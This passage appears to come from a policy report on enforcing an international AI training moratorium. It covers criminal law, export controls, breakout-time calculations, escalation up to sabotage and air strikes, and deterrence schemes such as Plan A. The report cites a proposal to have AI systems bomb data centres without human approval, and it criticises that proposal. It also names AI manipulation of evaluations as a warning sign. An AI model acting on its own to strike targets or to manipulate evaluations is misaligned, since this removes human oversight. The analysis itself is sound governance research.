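The parties can reduce the problem by settling as much as possible in advance. They could agree that a certain number of failed checks, or a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours, automatically counts as a breach. An official would then have to justify ignoring the evidence rather than acting on it. The parties could also have technical staff publish what they found and how confident they were, and leave governments to decide how to respond.

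The MIRI draft requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, and each runs its own verification programme, so neither depends on the other to report a violation. But the Executive Council makes formal findings of violation, and both countries have a veto there. If one accused the other, the accused would veto the finding, and the accuser would have to decide alone whether to respond.

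## Reaching companies and individuals

A moratorium would bind governments but not the private companies that build most advanced AI. If OpenAI or DeepSeek began a banned training run, the treaty's technical body could complain to the US or Chinese government, but it would have no power over the company or its engineers, so a national government would have to stop them.

### Making the banned act a crime at home

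Most weapons treaties reach companies and individuals by having each member promise to pass a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention does so in two articles, which VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* summarises. Article VII requires members to adopt the measures they need to meet their obligations, especially criminal law, and to report them to the OPCW. Article VI requires them to regulate private work with toxic chemicals anywhere under their jurisdiction or control.

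In Britain, companies and universities that handle listed chemicals report to the government, which sends national declarations to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, declarations of past activity are due within 90 days after the year ends, and plans for the coming year are due 60 or 90 days before it starts. An AI moratorium would need a much shorter cycle, because a company with a thousand H100s could start and finish a run at MIRI's limit between two annual declarations.

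By July 2025, 166 of the convention's 193 members had reported adopting some of these laws, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had laws covering everything the OPCW considers the minimum, which includes penalties, controls on chemicals and criminal law that also applies to acts abroad. The remaining 27 members had reported no such laws, and only nine of those had answered the latest request for information.

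Progress is also slow. In October 2003, about a third of members said they had laws covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The share is now two-thirds, although the comparison is rough because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. The number of countries with complete laws rose by only two in the latest year (OPCW, 2025). At that rate, the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years.

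Governments reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover laws rather than prosecutions. The OPCW (2026) helps members investigate and prosecute chemical crimes but does not prosecute anyone itself.

At this pace, a five-year halt would end before most countries had passed the necessary laws, so it would have to rely on existing laws and on the few countries that host large numbers of chips. A permanent ban would give almost every country time to pass criminal laws. Such broad coverage would be necessary because a company could train a banned model in any country without such a law.

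### Resolution 1540

In 2004, the Security Council used its power over all countries to pass Resolution 1540, which requires them to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (quoted in WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). A committee monitors how states carry this out, and its mandate runs until November 2032.

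Nearly every country, 185 in all, had filed a first report on its measures under Resolution 1540 by March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The same source says the committee's expert group had six of its nine intended members. In June, 157 countries had a national contact point, according to UNODA's *1540er* (2026), the UN disarmament office's newsletter on the resolution.

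None of these numbers measures compliance. The 1540 Committee keeps a table of each country's relevant laws, and its *1540 Matrices* page says these tables do not prejudge discussions elsewhere about whether a country is meeting its obligations. A similar resolution on AI would probably produce many new laws but little information about who was enforcing them.

Rules modelled on Resolution 1540 would leave a gap around companies that work for governments. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a company training a banned model on its government's orders would fall outside the definition.

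### The International Criminal Court as a model

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (February 2025), Pearce suggested learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Weapons inspectorates deal with governments, but a limit on compute would apply mainly to companies and individual researchers. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on private persons directly, so Pearce thinks anyone designing an AI treaty should study it alongside the IAEA and the OPCW.

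An AI treaty could borrow the International Criminal Court's (ICC) principle of complementarity, the rule that national courts come first. The ICC takes a case only if the countries with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to investigate and prosecute it genuinely. Under an AI treaty with this rule, a government that punished its own violators would keep control of the case, while one that protected them would risk losing it to an international court. The rule would also save negotiators from inventing a system for dividing cases between countries.

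The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, also imposes a duty to cooperate. Part 9 obliges members to arrest suspects, hand them over and help collect evidence. A banned training run could involve a company, its developers and its data centres in different countries. Pearce warns that even a strict enforcement system would be ineffective if it could not compel third parties to help.

Pearce wants international oversight mainly because of what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company could develop a banned model where the rules are weak and then profit from it where they are strict. The strict country can inspect work on its own soil, but it cannot reasonably be expected to review everything the company does elsewhere.

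The strict country could partly close that loophole without a court by requiring sellers to prove how they trained a model, using the kind of hashed records that declared data centres would keep, and barring any model without such proof. This would work against a company that wants customers, but not against one that keeps the model for its own use, which is the greater danger if the model can speed up AI research.

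Pearce has reservations about the comparison with the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC tries individuals, while the likely defendants under an AI treaty are companies. People may also see the crimes the ICC tries as far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development. Finally, Pearce thinks governments are unlikely to agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

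The first of these problems is the easiest to solve. In 2016, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, another international court, convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. The politics are much harder, since neither the United States nor China belongs to the ICC. Members do not always cooperate either. Mongolia had a duty to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, but it let him leave.

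The court is also slow. It began work in 2002 and reached its first verdict in 2012, six years after the defendant arrived in The Hague. A trial that slow could punish the people behind a banned training run but not stop it. The threat of prison might still discourage engineers, since they would share little of the profit and their employer could not serve the sentence for them.

### Licences, fines, exports and cloud customers

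National governments have faster ways to influence companies, and some of them work across borders.

Licensing is the most direct way to reach companies. A company would need approval before a large training run, and the regulator could attach conditions such as network taps or resident inspectors. However, a government's existing powers may not be enough to introduce licences. Just Security, writing about President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models, argues that the US government could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing scheme without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

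The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so foreign developers must comply to keep access to a large market. Pearce regards the Act as the closest existing analogue to a treaty that places duties on developers. Fines for prohibited uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. The Act does not prohibit training above any level of compute, so it would need a new rule to enforce a moratorium.

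Fines of this size may not deter companies. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. If the company thought it had a 26% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be about €156 million, far less than it might expect to earn from the world's most capable model. The EU could raise the percentage, but no fine can exceed what a company can pay.

Export controls can reach foreign companies that have no customers or offices in the country imposing them. The United States claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a buyer in a third country. A new restriction can stop shipments within days. It does not affect chips that buyers already have or chips made without American technology, and smugglers have evaded the existing controls on a large scale.

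Checks on cloud customers would catch violators who rent their chips. A run at MIRI's limit takes 1,000 H100s for 29 days, or roughly 700,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is a $1.4 million order, large enough for a cloud company to ask what it is for. But a customer could split the order among ten companies, each of which would see an account using only 100 chips. So cloud companies would have to compare records, or report large customers to an agency that could compare them.

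### What the fight against money laundering offers

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), thinks arms control is the wrong model for AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) points out that nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Banks are a closer comparison because they compete across borders and no single bank can contain the risk.

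The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members adopt the standards by consensus, and poorer countries take part mainly through regional bodies, according to Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries*. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards without ratifying a treaty. Each government then requires its banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

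Experts from other countries review how well each government is doing. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, a country that enters the follow-up process has a year to fix the problems found. If it fails, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The separate black list is harsher because it calls for extra checks or countermeasures against high-risk countries, which grey-listing does not automatically do (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025).

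The lists work because banks abroad become warier of customers from a listed country, which raises the cost of doing business there. A similar list for AI could require chip makers and cloud companies to scrutinise or refuse orders from countries that failed to police their own companies.

A second article, Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), proposes terms for such an agreement. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or unusual increases in chip use. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, companies would have to slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance makes sense.

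This approach suits a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, and Wagman considers it more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. It also depends on noticing the signs early, and only people inside a company would see some of them.

The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* supports the comparison but notes complaints that the FATF produces too many requirements and reacts slowly to new kinds of crime. In the latest review of the United States, assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and in December *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported their conclusion that the country was falling short. With another year to fix the problems, any listing would come almost two years after the visit. Peer review could therefore improve national laws but would be too slow to stop a training run.

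The American review also shows that the FATF is willing to criticise its most powerful member, but it has been more cautious about punishing powerful countries. In 2025 its black list contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF had suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted the country. An AI body would probably be as cautious with the United States and China if its other members depended on them for chips, markets or protection.

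| Lever | Whom it reaches | How fast | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | People and companies in the country, and sometimes its citizens abroad | Years to pass; months or years to convict | Countries without a law |
| Training licence | Companies operating in the country | Before a run starts, once a law exists | Companies that do not apply |
| Market ban or turnover fine | Anyone who sells there | Usually after the model is on sale | Models kept for internal use |
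| Export controls | Buyers of chips that depend on the controlling country's technology | Days, for new sales | Chips already delivered |
| Cloud customer checks | Anyone who rents chips | Before or during a run | Companies that own their chips |
| Peer review and blacklisting | Governments | About two years | Powerful countries |

### The American order of June 2026

Events in June 2026 show how quickly a government can act against a company. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order that Just Security analysed, which set up a voluntary system for the government to vet the most advanced models before release. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had taken both offline by that evening, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*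 (2026).

The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and tells AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. The episode ended after 18 days, when the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

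The government could move this fast because it used export-control powers it already had, needed no help from a foreign government, and was dealing with a domestic company that chose to obey at once.

For the same reasons, the episode is weak evidence about international reach. Customers abroad lost access, but only because an American company controlled the service. The order would have had no such effect on a Chinese laboratory, or on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It also restricted the use of two finished models without stopping Anthropic from training the next one, and a moratorium would have to stop training.

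The order also gave China no way to check what Anthropic was doing. A pause would depend on such checks, according to an Anthropic report quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

The way the government used its power would also be a problem in a treaty. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models but objected that the directive did not specify the security concerns and did not follow a transparent process set by statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and voiced suspicion that the administration's long feud with Anthropic had motivated it. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

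In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. An unpublished rule may be enough to control American companies, but it would not reassure a treaty partner, who could not tell whether the United States was applying it.

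### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei's pacing plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have ongoing access to a company, much like its employees do. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to accepting them and wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

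A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they publish or ask them to leave. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the White House accord six companies signed in September will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wagman adds that evaluators solve the problem inside a laboratory but not between rival countries. To help with a moratorium, evaluators would need a legal right to stay and permission to report violations to the other parties.

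Auditors of this kind could enforce a slowdown as well as a promise of safety. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could already, with little preparation, require its companies to slow down. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced by requiring companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers. Another option would require companies to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, with auditors checking the split.

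To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended, so the newest systems could not immediately help build their successors.

These rules are designed to slow a company down, and most would be too loose for a strict halt. With 70% of compute reserved for customers and 25% for safety research, a company with 200,000 H100s would still have 10,000 left over, which could reach MIRI's limit in three days.

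### Protecting people who report

Evaluators cannot watch everything, so they depend partly on employees who tell them where to look. But the people most likely to know about a hidden project have good reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements, shares in the company and the fear of never working in the field again.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed an undeclared hall of chips might not qualify. A moratorium would need to protect technicians, contractors and suppliers too.

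Informants could be rewarded as well as protected. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At that rate, an informant whose evidence led to a €600 million fine would receive at least €60 million, more than most engineers could expect to earn by staying silent.

Reporting to another country is more dangerous. An engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret training run could be charged with espionage or revealing trade secrets. The treaty would have to require each member to treat reports to the international inspectorate as lawful. A government running the project itself would probably ignore that requirement, so it would protect employees of private violators far better than state employees. The inspectorate would also have to offer asylum or relocation, and it would depend on other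 members to provide them.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has begun to consider permanent powers like those the administration improvised in June. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

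The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a moratorium needs, because its resident evaluators and limit on capabilities could cover models that a company never releases, which an approval rule that applies only at release would miss. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the bill, a draft with one Republican backer, is a long way from becoming law.

Even if Congress passed the law, it would not give other countries the right to see the evaluators' findings. The law would still be useful preparation for a treaty, because the United States could then carry one out through an agency that already had staff, legal powers and access to the companies.

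### One company in four countries

Suppose a company registered in Canada employs 40 researchers in Britain, rents 5,000 H100s in a third country and sells its models in Germany. Canada, Britain and Germany have joined a moratorium with MIRI's limit and passed laws to enforce it. The country hosting the chips has not joined. The company starts a banned training run that will take about six days, and a British researcher reports it on the second day.

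Britain can act first, because the researchers are breaking British law in Britain even though the chips are elsewhere. The police can question them, and a court can order them to disconnect. But the run may continue without them, because software can restart failed jobs. Any researchers who fly to the host country would be out of reach for the moment, but Britain could later charge those who are its citizens if its law covered acts abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's minimum standard requires.

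Canada can order the company to cancel the run, perhaps within a day, as the United States did with Anthropic. Directors who live in Canada would have a strong reason to obey. But if the rental contract were in the name of a subsidiary in the host country, the subsidiary's managers could refuse, and Canadian officials would have no authority to enter the building.

Germany and the EU can ban the model from sale and fine the company, but only after the training run. The threat of these penalties deters the company beforehand if it needs European customers, but has little effect if the company intends to use the model to build a better one.

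Proving the case would take evidence from three countries, since Britain has the researchers' laptops, Canada has the company's accounts and the host country has the computer logs. A duty to cooperate would bind Britain and Canada but not the host. If Canada protected the company, an international court could step in under the principle of complementarity, but it would still need British or Canadian police to make arrests.

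The host is the only country that could reliably stop the run in time, by cutting the power. The moratorium's members could not oblige it to do so. They could have prevented the problem by banning exports of large numbers of chips to any country that had not accepted the rules, as the MIRI draft proposes. Once the chips have arrived, the members can only offer the host something it wants or threaten to cut off future supplies, and they have four days left to persuade it.

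## Responding to a violation

In the example of the Canadian company, the members of the moratorium had four days to persuade the host country to cut the power. Whether a response comes soon enough depends on a condition that nuclear specialists call timely warning:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied this condition when they limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium. Under those limits, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

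### Breakout time for a hidden cluster

If a violator's hidden chips are already running, the shortest possible breakout time is the computation required divided by the cluster's speed. The table assumes 40% utilisation, as before.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
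| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A real project would take longer because of experiments and failed runs. But a violator who starts from an existing model could need much less computation, so Scher and colleagues set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. In their draft, post-training includes any further training of models that predate the agreement. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass that limit in seven hours.

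Suppose investigators take 60 days to find a hidden site, governments take six days to hear the explanation and send inspectors, and stopping the run takes another 14. The largest cluster they could stop in time is

FLOP needed ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 80 days).

A violator would need about 36,000 H100-equivalents to finish training a dangerous model before governments could stop the run if models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 360 if they become dangerous at 10²⁴. Investigators may miss deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 or more, so governments could not expect to stop every run of 10²⁴ FLOP before it finished.

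### A margin below the dangerous level

A legal cap well below the dangerous level gives governments time to act after a violation begins. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a violator would pass MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on the third day but need more than nine more months to reach 10²⁶. If the cap were also 10²⁶, the run would become illegal only as the dangerous model was finished. MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters lets governments act even earlier, because having a hidden cluster above the limit is a violation before any training starts. The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP would have to rely on their licensing rules, which begin at 10²⁵, for early warning.

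Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and it falls as algorithms improve. A hundredfold margin below that level could disappear in as little as 2.6 years, so the margin would help a short halt far more than a permanent ban.

Open violations leave much less time to respond, because a government that expels the inspectors can also use its declared chips. Five million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google owned at the end of 2025, could in theory perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 14 hours. Connecting that many chips for one run would take much longer, but probably not long enough for sanctions to work. The parties would have to prepare in advance, for instance by keeping chips in small isolated groups or where the other side can reach them.

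Dismantling the world's chips would make an open breakout much slower, but it would also make any hidden cluster more valuable, because nobody else would have the hardware to catch up.

### The ladder of responses

Governments could begin with a question and end with an air strike.

| Response | Who can act | How fast | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any party | Reply within five days under the MIRI draft | None, unless the violator stops |
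| Inspection | Treaty inspectors, if the host admits them | About six days after the first complaint | Confirms the run; stopping it needs the host's help |
| Suspension of chip supply | Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment | Days | None on chips already delivered |
| Sanctions | Large economies or the Security Council | Days to impose, months or years to hurt | Indirect |
| Sabotage | States with strong intelligence agencies | Often years to prepare, then hours | Delays or spoils the run |
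| Destruction | States with forces in range | Hours or days, if the forces are ready | Ends the run at a known site |

Asking for **clarification** has resolved honest misunderstandings. In 1973, American satellites spotted what looked like new Soviet missile silos, which an arms agreement had banned. Soviet officials explained that they were launch-control bunkers, and the United States eventually accepted this. Asking works less well when a government is cheating. American officials began objecting to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that it violated a treaty on missile defence.

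Inspection can clear an innocent site, but it may come late. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. An American team visited nine months later, after talks that also produced food aid, and found empty tunnels. A demand for access can also prompt a country to leave an agreement. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, weeks after the IAEA demanded to see two suspected nuclear waste sites.

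**Suspending chip supply** is quick and reversible, but the United States has struggled to maintain even its present restrictions. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). By December it had approved sales of the more capable H200. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to fear of trade disruption. The future of the controls was still open a year later, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) described a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and considered a middle path more likely.

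Steinfeld (2025) argues that export controls often miss their aims, or risk missing them, even when governments enforce them. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated such controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws on that experience and, as its title suggests, describes China as a more difficult target.

**Sanctions** can be automatic. The Iran deal let any remaining participant restore United Nations sanctions within 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025, about six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. Russia and China rejected the decision. An AI agreement could use the same automatic trigger, but 30 days is longer than 100,000 hidden chips would need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

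**Sabotage** can work without an army. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a malicious computer program found in 2010, to the United States and Israel. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and later expanded the programme. Data centres also have weak points. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

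**Destruction** is the fastest way to stop a run at a known site, but its longer-term record is mixed. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in a secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the country's most highly enriched uranium was.

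The standard of proof should rise with the harm that a mistake would cause. Suppose wrongly halting chip shipments would do a hundredth of the harm of ignoring a real violation. By the rule for weighing false accusations against missed violations, governments should halt shipments once the probability of a violation passes about 1%. If a mistaken air strike would be as harmful as ignoring a violation, they should wait until the probability is above 50%. Strong evidence takes time to gather, so an air strike, the only response that reliably stops a training run, may take the longest to justify.

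### MIRI's readiness to use force

The case for military enforcement begins with self-preservation. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the MIRI draft, argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide, so they would obey a ban and help enforce it. A leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might still try to build it. The page argues that the major powers should clearly warn such a leader that they would respond with force, so that they never have to use it.

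This threat also covers countries outside the agreement, which a treaty cannot bind. Scher and colleagues' draft would make intent easier to establish by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence. They put a dispute process before "Protective Actions" to minimise unnecessary ones.

The book cites the June 2025 strike on Iran as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. A similar strike on a data centre in China, Russia or the United States would probably escalate. A target that did not believe superintelligence was dangerous might retaliate. The threat is therefore most credible against smaller countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, and least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

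A mistaken strike would be especially damaging if the target had been complying. It would show other members that obeying the rules does not protect them, and encourage them to move their chips underground.

### Plan A's exposed computers

The AI Futures Project wants the parties to enter "mutually assured compute destruction" on purpose. American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada would be within the other side's reach. Their chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

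The main attraction of this arrangement is speed. The parties would build the means of response into the agreement, so nobody would have to assemble a coalition or move an army after an open violation. An attack on a remote data centre would also kill far fewer people than one on a city, which makes the threat easier to believe.

Fast responses matter especially in Plan A because the stock of chips keeps growing while software progress pauses. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the world's compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway phase of AI progress five times faster, a phase that would otherwise last a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also quickly apply published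 algorithms whose use the agreement had banned.

Detecting the violation or destroying the chips could take too long. The violator could disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, send troops to defend the buildings, or copy the model elsewhere before the attack. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own exposed data centres.

Forethought worries most that the injured government would decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that stops governments from launching a nuclear attack could, under Plan A, stop China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

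China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some chips in reserve, beyond the other's reach. China has 8% of this reserve compute and the United States has 80%. If the two countries destroyed the rest of each other's compute, China would go from having roughly half as much as the United States to a tenth as much.

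Forethought suggests, as a possible fix, programming AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval, which would remove the hesitation. It would also remove the last chance for a person to recognise a false alarm, and it conflicts with the plan's purpose of keeping AI under human control.

False alarms are more likely than in nuclear deterrence because the evidence is less clear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts who often disagree would have to judge an AI breakthrough. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the plan's scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method in 2031, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree to ban it.

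A government could also start the destruction for reasons unrelated to a violation. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres. One of the planners replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and asked for better proposals for governing it. That is a fair argument for trying to negotiate, but it does not explain why either government would expose its economy to this risk before agreeing on the rules.

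Friedman, who warned of a first strike during a false alarm, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive such an attack, whereas Plan A's data centres are valuable and exposed.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of hardware and letting software advance slowly, though new algorithms reach covert projects more easily than chips do. Under a strict halt with a cap on chip production, neither hardware nor software would advance much, so a breakdown would be less sudden than under Plan A. The parties could also retaliate with less disruption, since fewer industries would depend on the exposed data centres.

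### The threat to throttle trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a deal that slows both countries. They propose the threat as leverage for reaching an agreement, but governments could also use it to enforce one.

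Trade restrictions have advantages over bombing. Governments can tighten them gradually, lift them if they were imposed by mistake, and use them against a nuclear-armed country with much less risk of war. Restrictions based on a false accusation would cause financial losses but probably no deaths.

However, both sides bear the cost. According to McFaul (2026) in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. China can also retaliate against politically important industries. In September 2025, ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* cited a Reuters report that American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars in soybean sales to China as trade talks stalled. A president facing such losses might decide that the evidence of a violation was too weak to act on.

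Trade pressure also works too slowly to stop a training run, so it is mainly useful for deterring one before it begins. But a few years of lost exports would probably not deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and powerful.

The threat may also weaken over time. ChinaFile notes that Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. If China stops depending on American technology, threatening to withhold it will no longer work. Heavy restrictions meant to force China into a deal could speed this up and leave less trade to cut off after a violation. The threat therefore suits a halt of a few years better than a permanent ban.

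### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a doctrine of deterrence that does not require a treaty. Its proponents expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival. The methods range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically damaging the data centre. If every government expects such sabotage, none should try to gain a monopoly on power through AI.

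The doctrine's strength is that it relies on what states would want to do anyway. A government can act without a rival's consent, a vote in an international council or proof that would satisfy a court. Covert sabotage also lets the victim avoid retaliating in public. Under a moratorium, sabotage could be a backup for the period between finding a violation and getting other governments to act.

A disadvantage of secrecy is that engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, since large training runs often break down on their own, as Meta's Llama 3 run did every few hours. The violator would then lose time without learning that it had been caught. A government might also blame a rival for an accidental failure and retaliate. To reduce the danger of escalation, proponents of MAIM recommend communicating escalation ladders clearly, making data centres more transparent, and building them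 far from cities.

The threat of sabotage may lead a state to disperse its chips, bury them or put them near civilians. Brookings considers data centres costly to conceal, which supports deterrence by sabotage as long as dangerous training needs very large sites. As the compute needed falls, saboteurs would have to find and enter a growing number of small sites.

The ability to carry out sabotage is also hard to maintain for decades. Defenders repair the flaws that an attack exposes, and an agency that has secretly entered a network can lose its access at the next upgrade. Enforcing a permanent ban through sabotage would therefore require continuing espionage against every potential violator, including countries that had obeyed the rules for years.

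### Inducements to comply

Another view is that shared benefits and access to permitted AI encourage compliance more effectively than penalties. These inducements act before a violation, so unlike penalties they do not depend on timely warning.

Scher describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain of this kind, in which countries without nuclear weapons got access to nuclear power as compensation. The MIRI draft's commentary similarly suggests offering members security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they produce. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI alone. This underestimates the offer's value, because a country can still defeat a low training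 limit by hosting a few thousand chips for someone else.

North Korea provides some evidence that inducements can work. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, whereas later sanctions did not stop the country from testing six bombs. But North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment during the freeze, so the benefits did not secure full compliance.

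Promises must also hold after a change of government. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after receiving security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, and Russia invaded it 20 years later. A country considering an AI moratorium would have good reason to prefer data centres on its own soil to a promise of future help.

Some benefits are also easy to withdraw. If members used permitted AI through data centres abroad, the operators could cut off a violator within minutes, without attacking anything. That would hurt a country whose businesses relied on the service, but it would do little to a government that had its own hidden chips.

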